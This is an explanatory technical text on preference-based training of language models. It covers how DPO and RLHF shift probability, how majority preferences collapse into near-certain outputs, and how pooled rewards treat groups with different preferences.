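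Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on three responses, a, b and c, using one comparison per pair, in which a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on a at every β they tried. The IPO loss is lowest when a, b and c have probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 for β = 0.1.

Another test was meant to show DPO eliminating a response that never wins. In the dataset as printed, however, a and b each beat the other once and c is never compared, so neither loss has a gradient on c's logit. The claim still holds for a response that loses its only comparison, because h is then unbounded. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to future work.

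### What a pair leaves undetermined

The loss depends on two responses only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each of them a probability of 0.01. During training, the preferred response falls to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.00001. Then

h = ln(0.005/0.01) − ln(0.00001/0.01) = −0.69 + 6.91 = 6.21

At β = 0.1, the loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.43, even though the preferred response is half as likely as before and nearly 0.015 of the probability mass has moved to responses that no one judged.

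Many other policies have the same loss. Suppose a reward model scored the preferred response 0.62, the rejected one 0 and everything else 0.31. With β = 0.1, the tilted distribution would raise the preferred response's probability to 0.19 and lower the rejected one's to 0.0004. The ratio between them is again about 500 to 1, so DPO's loss on this pair is the same for a policy that makes the preferred response 19 times as likely and one that makes it half as likely. The RLHF objective distinguishes these two policies because the reward model scores every response the policy samples and the KL penalty covers all of them. Its scores for unfamiliar responses may be wrong, but they give the objective a definite optimum.

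IPO has the same gap. At β = 0.1, its loss is zero when h is exactly 5, which a policy can achieve by lowering the preferred response's probability to 0.005 and the rejected one's to about 0.00003. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in a comparison. Infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss in this example, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the other two responses' probabilities.

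One judged pair provides one number about a distribution over an enormous set of responses. The starting model, how its parameters generalize, and the length of training determine the rest of the distribution.

Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is unavoidable under certain conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several papers that observed this decline, including one that argues DPO must cause it. The argument holds if the reference model already reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, as it roughly would after fine-tuning on them. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over those responses is then −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy other than the reference model. If the preferred responses are unlike what the reference model usually writes, their likelihood can rise.

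### Where the probability goes

The decline in the example could not happen if each response had its own logit. A gradient step that increases ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻) would then raise the logit of y⁺, lower that of y⁻ by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. A real model shares its parameters among responses and generates them one token at a time, and each of these properties lets probability move to other responses in a different way.

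*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of shared parameters, which it calls likelihood displacement. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying a hidden state, which summarizes the text so far, by the token's vector. When the responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also becomes more likely.

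In an invented one-dimensional example, the vectors are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = 1, which changes the logits by 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The logit for "No" rises relative to the logit for "Never", which lowers the loss, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. After a short round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase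 "yes".

For longer responses, the theory predicts that the probability of the preferred response falls most when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. Experiments confirmed this by training on groups of 512 pairs, ranked by a similarity score computed from the model's hidden states. The most similar pairs caused the largest declines, while the least similar pairs made the preferred responses more likely.

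*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from the softmax function. As in reward training, penalizing one token mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. The table shows one large step on an invented distribution of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
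|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

Token D had only 0.1 percent of the probability, but penalizing it cuts the probabilities of B and C by more than half. Penalizing the common token A instead makes B and C slightly more likely.

Ordinary reward training penalizes a rare token only when the policy samples it. Off-policy DPO, which uses responses written by people or other models, penalizes such tokens on every pass through the data. Where the two responses have the same preceding text, the push on the preferred token cancels the squeezing. After the responses diverge, their preceding texts differ, and the squeezing on the rejected one no longer cancels exactly.

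At the start of training, the weight σ(−βh) does little to limit updates on easy pairs, because h measures change from the reference model. Even if the reference model already makes the rejected response a million times less likely than the preferred one, h is zero and DPO gives the pair the same weight as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to these easy rejected responses and their poorly regulated gradients, rather than to preference training itself.

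Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and then trained them with DPO. During DPO, none of the log-probabilities they tracked for preferred responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both increased. They also summed the log-probabilities of the most probable token at each position of a preferred response, given the text before it. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses. This is direct evidence that DPO sharpened the next-token distributions, though the measurement used text from the dataset, not the model's own samples.

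To weaken the effect, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well, so that they were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47 percent of comparisons against the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. The judges compared quality, so these results don't show whether the model also kept more variety.

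*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It traces the problem to updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that penalizes curvature.

However, the two effects can change variety in opposite directions. Squeezing adds probability to the most likely output, which narrows the policy. In the OLMo-1B example, "No" was already the most likely token, and displacement removed nearly all of its probability. The contrast makes sense because single-token responses share the same preceding text, so the squeezing cancels and only the geometry of the token vectors matters. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is therefore poor evidence of diversity collapse unless researchers also check which responses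 became more likely.

Training on the model's own samples helps with squeezing but not with displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that it weakens squeezing because a rejected response that the model wrote itself is usually not very improbable. But Razin and colleagues found severe displacement when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals, using two of its own responses to each unsafe prompt. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pairs were very similar. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO usually improves the model.

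### Whether DPO is mass-covering

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO minimizes forward KL to the tilted distribution, while RLHF minimizes reverse KL. If so, DPO should be mass-covering and RLHF mode-seeking whenever the policy cannot match its target. Ji and colleagues regard this as a weakness of DPO and propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which uses reverse KL instead.

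Their theorem concerns a generalized DPO loss. For each prompt, training samples K responses from the reference model and assigns each a target share proportional to exp(r/β). It then fits the policy's shares to these targets by minimizing forward KL. As K goes to infinity, the shares cover the whole distribution and the gradient becomes that of forward KL to G. The theorem's general form also allows β to be applied to the policy instead of the reward, as in DPO. Training then fits a distribution proportional to π^β·π_ref^(1−β) to the target, and this distribution stays closer to the reference model than π does.

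Ordinary DPO trains on two responses and a label marking which one is preferred. Its loss is a forward KL between that label and the policy's implicit prediction of which response is preferred, not between distributions over responses. In the earlier example, the policy that lowered the preferred response's probability to 0.005 has a forward KL of about 0.51 from the tilted distribution, even if it leaves the relative probabilities of the unjudged responses unchanged. Fitting by forward KL would therefore raise that probability again. But the policy and the tilted distribution have the same DPO loss, so DPO on that pair favors neither.

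The experiments by Ji and colleagues mostly measure reward. When EXO and DPO learned directly from preferences on a summarization task, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 83 percent of the time, and DPO's 57 percent of the time. With a reward model, generalized DPO improved when K rose to 4 and got worse at 8. They attribute the decline to forward KL spreading the policy too widely. They estimated the policies' densities for only one movie-review prompt, using a model from the GPT-2 family, and found that DPO gave too much probability to responses that were unlikely under the starting model, which fits the forward-KL account.

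More recent measurements give the claim little support. The Olmo 3 results from Karouzos and colleagues imply that DPO removed more than a third of the semantic diversity remaining after supervised fine-tuning in the direct-answer branch, but only about a tenth in the branch that reasons at length. Since the same method had such different effects, the direction of KL cannot be the main influence on how much diversity survives DPO.

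These figures don't rule out a forward-KL fit, because a mass-covering policy only needs to be as varied as its target, and a small β can make the target narrow. They also don't allow a fair comparison between DPO and RL, since RL started from a model whose outputs DPO had already made less varied. A fair test would train with each method from the same checkpoint on the same preferences and compare the variety of outputs at equal reward.

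Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, apply almost the opposite label. They call methods mode-seeking if they sample from the policy or push down the likelihood of some responses. DPO and IPO do only the second, while supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses does neither. On both small artificial problems and full-sized language models, methods that did at least one generally achieved higher rewards than purely supervised methods. The advantage was largest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model.

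The disagreement is partly about what "mode-seeking" means. Ji and colleagues use it to describe where an imperfect policy ends up with unlimited samples. Tajwar and colleagues mean that a method can quickly move probability onto some of the high-reward responses, and they acknowledge that all these methods would find the same optimum with full data coverage and unlimited computation. A method could therefore be mode-seeking in their sense and still fit a broad target if training continued.

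DPO's update partly resembles both forward and reverse KL. If each response has its own logit, the push on a preferred response does not depend on how probable that response is, so a rare response gets as large a push as a common one. Forward KL also pushes strongly on responses that have too little probability. For the rejected response, the loss keeps falling as its probability approaches zero, which resembles the zero-forcing of reverse KL. When each prompt has only one preferred and one rejected response, neither push preserves the probability of good responses outside that pair.

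*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of learning from preferred and rejected responses separately. Early in training, the preferred responses moved the model toward the endpoints the study tracked, while the rejected responses worked against that movement. The rejected responses had a clear effect on the endpoints only later, and only outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this could help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. If learning from rejected responses also narrows the range of a model's outputs, that narrowing would be most likely to appear on prompts unlike the training data.

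## How a majority preference becomes near-certainty

Human judges often disagree, and both RLHF and DPO turn their judgments into a reward. Even if that reward predicts exactly how many judges prefer each response, the optimal policy can give the majority's choice almost every time.

### From a share of judges to a reward gap

The conversion relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. As in the derivation of DPO, the probability P that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards. Solving the model for that gap gives

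r₁ − r₂ = ln( P/(1 − P) )

If 75 percent of judges prefer y₁, the reward gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A reward model's training loss is lowest when the model predicts the observed share, so with enough comparisons the model recovers this gap.

The tilted distribution divides the gap by β before exponentiating it:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · ( P/(1 − P) )^(1/β)

When the reference model assigns equal probability to the two responses, a 75 percent preference produces odds of 3 to 1 at β = 1, the same as among the judges. At β = 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, so the trained model almost never produces the response that a quarter of the judges preferred.

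| Judges who prefer y₁ | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3 × 10⁹⁵ to 1 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same power law and reports that β in RLHF and DPO is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

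Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They point out that it can occur even with a perfect reward model, whereas others had blamed overfitted reward models or the use of a single reward for people with different preferences. A reward gap of 1.10 is enough to cause collapse, so it doesn't require the infinite gaps that arise in DPO when one response wins every comparison.

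The value β = 1 is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards have a natural scale, on which a gap is the logarithm of the judges' odds. Real reward models often have the wrong scale. If one underfits and assigns the two responses a gap of half of ln 3, β = 0.5 restores the judges' 3-to-1 odds. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting β can correct an imperfect reward model this way.

### The regularizer that matches preferences

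A policy is preference matching, in the definition of Xiao and colleagues, if

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all responses. With two responses, this reproduces the judges' odds. With more, it gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who would pick it as the best of all, provided that the Bradley–Terry model extends to choices among many options.

To find an objective with this optimum, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R of the policy's own probability to the reward:

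maximize over π:  Σ π(y) [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant

For a preference-matching policy, r(y) equals ln π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

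R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

C₁ and C₂ don't affect the optimum because their average contributions are the same for every policy: C₁ adds a fixed amount, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so preference matching requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. This result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

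An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 contributes −ln π + ln π_ref. Matching the judges' odds requires the first term, but the second multiplies those odds by the reference model's. If the reference model favors the minority's answer by 9 to 1, a 75 percent preference for the other answer leaves the minority's answer ahead by 3 to 1. Other f-divergences also carry over the reference model's bias, and they fail to match the judges' odds even when the reference model is neutral. With a forward-KL penalty at β = 1, for example, a 75 percent preference then produces odds of 2.6 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

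The reference model's bias can be extreme. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, one response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because each additional token lowers a response's probability. If so, the lopsided ratios don't show that the model is much more likely to express one opinion than another, because it could express the same opinion in many responses of different lengths.

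### Matching preferences over text

Like any strong entropy bonus, this one also raises the probability of the many meaningless strings a model could write. After Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain method, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures uncertainty per token, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 2,344 equally likely ones. Their other model, Llama-2-7B, did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF, but it filled one output with the word "thank".

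Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a conditional version. The entropy term, −ln π, applies to responses whose probability under the reference model reaches a threshold. The ordinary penalty term, −ln(π/π_ref), applies to all others and discourages text that is improbable under the reference model. They prove that the responses that reach the threshold then have the right proportions relative to each other.

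The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three complete responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.3 or more, and for answers of a hundred tokens there would usually be none. If the training code had applied the threshold to complete responses, the method would have been almost identical to ordinary RLHF. The results were quite different from those of ordinary RLHF, so the code probably applied the threshold to individual tokens, which the proof does not cover.

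A policy that matches judges' preferences perfectly over strings may still not match them over opinions. Suppose 75 percent of judges prefer any suggestion of coffee to any suggestion of tea, and the model has one way to suggest coffee and ten ways to suggest tea. Each tea suggestion is a third as likely as the coffee suggestion, but together the ten outweigh it by 10 to 3, so the policy suggests coffee only 23 percent of the time.

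Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public set of 112,000 human comparisons, using PPO. For each test prompt, they drew two responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the two and the reward model's predicted preference. The table shows the settings for which they make their main claims of 29 and 41 percent improvement. In these runs, β divides the reward, and the penalty keeps a weight of 1.

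| | Matching divergence | Average length (tokens) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, conditional matching (0.3) | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, conditional matching (0.5) | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

The policies came closer to the reward model's preferences, but their entropy fell and their responses became more than twice as long. The entropy term may explain the extra length, because −ln π is never negative and its sum can grow as a response gets longer. Length may also partly explain why the match improved. If most responses are similar in length, their probabilities differ less, and the divergence can fall even if the opinions in the responses stay the same. Xiao and colleagues did not ask people whether the outputs reflected their preferences.

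### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. They start by splitting the KL divergence in two:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. An ordinary penalty gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy a weight of its own, w:

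maximize over π:  E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + w·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

This is the same as adding an entropy bonus of weight w − β to an ordinary KL penalty, so the optimal odds between two responses are

( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) )^(β/w) · ( P/(1 − P) )^(1/w)

SPL's distinguishing feature is its bonus, which Slocum and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude larger than usual in reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives an answer that 75 percent of judges prefer.

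| Objective | Reference model 9 to 1 against | Reference model neutral | Reference model 9 to 1 in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.9998% |
| SPL, w = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| SPL, w = 1, β = 0.1 | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Preference matching, w = 1, β = 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The policy overweights the majority because entropy receives too little weight at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, but with a neutral reference model and β = 1, the policy matches the judges' shares exactly, and with no penalty it always gives the favorite.

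SPL resembles raising the temperature, except that it flattens the distribution over whole responses instead of over each next token. Flattening the distribution token by token soon produces nonsense, because one unlikely token can make the rest of the response incoherent. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it used more names but also produced fragments of code, while SPL with w = 2β varied the stories and kept them readable.

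They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preference data and drew 128 solutions to each mathematics problem. On the hard problems in GSM8K, SPL solved 58.3 percent at least once, compared with 48.8 percent for DPO and 54.1 percent for DPO at a temperature of 1.1. On medium problems, DPO solved more, 85.3 percent compared with 81.1 percent for SPL. DPO also solved more of the hard GSM8K problems when both methods used min-p sampling, which discards improbable tokens before each draw.

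These results provide little evidence about preference matching, because w was only 1.1 or 1.2 times β. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.12, a 75 percent preference still becomes odds of about 9,500 to 1. Slocum and colleagues found that a setting between ordinary training and full matching worked best. They suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is random error, which a policy should not reproduce.

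### Whether people who split 3 to 1 should get answers that split 3 to 1

Game-theoretic alignment uses the same comparisons to find a policy whose responses judges would prefer to those of any rival policy. In the 75 percent case, the winning strategy is to give the favorite every time rather than 75 percent of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth transformation of the payoffs makes this approach match preferences exactly.

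Matching also has a direct disadvantage. Suppose 75 percent of people want answer A, the rest want B, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. The table shows the chance that a person sees the answer they want at least once.

| Answers the person sees | Always A | 3 to 1 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 92% | 94% |

For k independent answers, the best odds are 3^(1/(k−1)) to 1. Matching the 3-to-1 preference is therefore best for two answers, but it gives too much variety for one answer and too little for three or more. The exponent 1/(k−1) corresponds to 1/β, so β = 0.1 means k = 1.1, which suits people who almost never look at a second answer.

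Neither side of the debate defends matching on factual questions. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts whose answer depends on opinion or preference. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) cautions that the population may be misinformed, and that the share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true. If 75 percent of people believed a false claim, a matching policy would assert it 75 percent of the time. The paper also objects that, with sampling, someone who asks once sees only one position. It favors a single response that describes how opinion is divided.

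Matching makes more sense when the task is to reproduce a population's opinions, as in simulating a survey. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, 56.8 percent of the question–country pairs have no option with more than 60 percent support. In one example, the most popular option had 30 percent support, but a model that answered directly concentrated on a single option.

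In matters of taste, the case for matching depends on what happens across many users. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. Always choosing the slightly more popular word does no harm in one sentence, but it changes the language if millions of people use the same model. They cite Kobak and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favors became far more common in academic papers after its release. This argument supports variety in general more than exact proportions.

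Someone who uses a model repeatedly may want either variety or consistency. A person who asks for ten story ideas gains little from ten versions of the most popular one. But a person who always prefers B would get it only a quarter of the time from a matching policy, and would do better if the model learned their preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists learning individual preferences as one of several alternatives to random sampling, along with showing several answers at once and writing a consensus statement. In the example, where people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, showing both answers would satisfy everyone, while two random draws would satisfy 81 percent.

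Defenders of proportional policies also appeal to fairness. With a single answer, matching lowers overall satisfaction from 75 to 62.5 percent but raises the minority's from 0 to 25 percent. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that ordinary RLHF wrongs minorities whose preferences are perfectly consistent, because their influence depends on how often they appear in the data. It proposes optimizing separate rewards for different kinds of preference, which need not involve random answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defends proportionality as a principle, requiring that each answer's probability not fall too far below the share of people who favor it most. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under a rule that always picks the favorite, a group that moves its answer from 49 to 51 percent of the votes raises that answer's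 probability from 0 to 100 percent, while under exact matching the probability rises by only two percentage points.

Whether the minority preference deserves a share of the probability also depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one of the datasets they used. If every comparison split 75 to 25, two randomly chosen raters would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. That split could arise because a quarter of the raters always preferred the less popular response, or because every rater chose it by mistake a quarter of the time. Matching the split would represent the minority's preference in the first case and reproduce errors in the second, but a reward model trained only on the pooled comparisons would be the same in both.

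## One reward fitted to people who disagree

A reward fitted to comparisons of only two responses can match the judges' split exactly, but a small β may then push the policy's probability of giving the minority's choice close to zero. With three or more responses, pooling the comparisons of people who disagree can distort the reward before policy training begins.

### Two groups and three responses

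Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The judges see every pair equally often and always follow their own ranking. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Share the reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
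| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward ranks B above A, although A is most judges' first choice. If all three responses are equally likely under the reference model, A's probability under the tilted distribution is 38 percent at β = 1, 5 percent at β = 0.1 and practically zero at β = 0.01.

No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, because in the Bradley–Terry model the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, and B always beats C here. The fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair is compared. If more than half of the comparisons were between A and B, with the rest split evenly, A would have the higher reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a response's reward is implicitly relative to the other responses in the reward model's training data. New data can therefore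 change the rewards even if nobody's preferences change.

A more capable reward model doesn't remove the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from responses that the model's representation fails to distinguish, and the other from comparisons that no single score can fit consistently. A richer representation reduces the first part but increases the second.

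In the example, a model that couldn't tell B from C would fit both comparisons with A perfectly but predict an even split between B and C. Its excess loss would average 0.23 nats per comparison, all from that missing distinction. A model that distinguishes all three has an average excess loss of 0.11 nats, all from inconsistency. It fits better overall but, unlike the first model, ranks B above A. Dong and colleagues extend their results to DPO.

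### What a Borda count rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes that judges compare every pair equally often and that each response can have any reward.

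The reason is visible in the condition for the lowest loss. For every response a,

Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ P(a beats b)

where both sums run over all responses b, and a response ties with itself. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more wins on the right must have a higher reward. In the example, the averages over the other two responses are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

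A Borda count favors responses with a high average position. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 percent of the judges rank A last. A response that many people love and many others dislike can therefore lose to one that nobody dislikes. The count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the other 60 percent claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, then A would win with 0.6, against 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C.

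Strength of feeling has almost no influence on the reward, because a comparison records only which response a judge prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20 percent who need it and costs everyone else 1 unit. Its average value is 1.2, but it loses 80 percent of comparisons, so including it gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out. If it were worth only 2 units to the students who need it, the average value would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone.

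Pooling is less harmful when disagreement is random. The fitted reward ranks responses by their average value if people's deviations from each average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Errors of judgment might meet these conditions, but two groups with opposite tastes do not.

### The max-min impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, calculate how badly a single reward can serve one group. For a group u, they compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy π_u that would be optimal for that group alone:

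gap(u) = J_u(π_u) − J_u(π_pooled)

J_u is the usual penalized objective, with the group's own reward. Their theorem states that

gap(u) ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

The group's share of the population is η. ε measures how unusual its preferences are, by how much farther the group is from a comparison group than any other group is. D limits the size of the features used to compute the reward, λ depends on how well those features separate responses, and L grows as the policy's smallest probability shrinks. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or more unusual.

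The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward that is linear in the features, and a positive minimum probability for every response. It also assumes that one reward reproduces the pooled preferences exactly, which is impossible in the three-response example, and that one group is uniquely far from the others. In the proof, "minority" refers to this group because its preferences are unusual, whatever its size.

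The printed bound is stronger than its proof supports. The proof squares the difference between the pooled and group rewards but fails to square ε(1 − η), and it overlooks a factor of β in the curvature of the objective. The qualitative conclusion survives, because the identity behind the tilted distribution gives the gap exactly:

gap(u) = β · KL(π_pooled‖π_u)

This gap is positive whenever the two policies differ. Suppose 80 percent of people are in a group that prefers one response to another 90 percent of the time, and the rest are in a group with the reverse preference. Pooled together, people prefer the first response 74 percent of the time. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the gap is 1.16 for the smaller group and 0.10 for the larger one. At β = 0.1, the gaps are 2.20 and almost zero. As β falls further, the smaller group's gap stops growing, because it cannot exceed the difference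 between that group's rewards for the two responses by more than the penalty can add.

The impossibility theorem compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group. No single policy can equal two different tailored policies, so even a policy trained on several rewards would have a positive gap for at least one group. The theorem therefore limits what any shared policy can do, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap a better reward could close.

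### Majority cycles

Some populations have no consistent majority ranking. Suppose 40 percent of judges rank three responses A, B, C, 20 percent rank them B, C, A, and 40 percent rank them C, A, B. Then 80 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, so any scalar reward must contradict the majority on at least one pair. The Borda counts for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so the pooled reward puts A above C even though most judges prefer C to A.

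Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair of responses is tied, a reward can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. For three responses, they estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. If at least three judges rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

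They obtain a similar result when some responses are better than others, using a model in which judges build their rankings by repeatedly drawing a response with probability proportional to its quality weight. But the population as a whole has no cycle in that model, because the better response in any pair wins more than half the time. The theorem holds the number of judges fixed while adding responses, which creates more near-ties, and in some of these the majority of a small panel prefers the worse response. The result is therefore strong evidence that small panels can produce cycles, but weaker evidence that large populations have cyclic preferences.

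### What the alternatives guarantee

The table shows the results of applying four methods to the 60–40 population and to the cycle, with a negligible KL penalty. The max-min row uses assumed values of 2, 1 and 0 for every group's first, second and third choices.

| Method | 60–40 population | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Always B | Always A |
| Max-min | A 33%, B 67% | 33% each |
| Nash learning | Always A | A 20%, B 20%, C 60% |
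| Proportional | A 60%, B 40% | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% |

Chakraborty and colleagues propose the max-min method, which maximizes the average reward of the worst-off group. They first learn a separate reward for each group by alternately assigning each judge to the reward that best predicts that judge's comparisons and refitting each reward to the comparisons of its assigned judges. They then train the policy by repeatedly raising the average reward of whichever group is doing worst.

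The max-min guarantee depends on comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise preferences determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant. Adding 1 to every reward in the 40 percent group changes none of its preferences but moves the max-min policy to 67 percent A. Max-min also doesn't guarantee variety, because if one compromise response suits every group well enough, the best policy always gives it.

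Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a remedy. It estimates a distribution of rewards for each response across the hidden context, instead of a single reward. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons favored helpful responses and half favored harmless ones. The observed text explained 53 percent of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 percent on the two halves, so the method detected the conflict between them.

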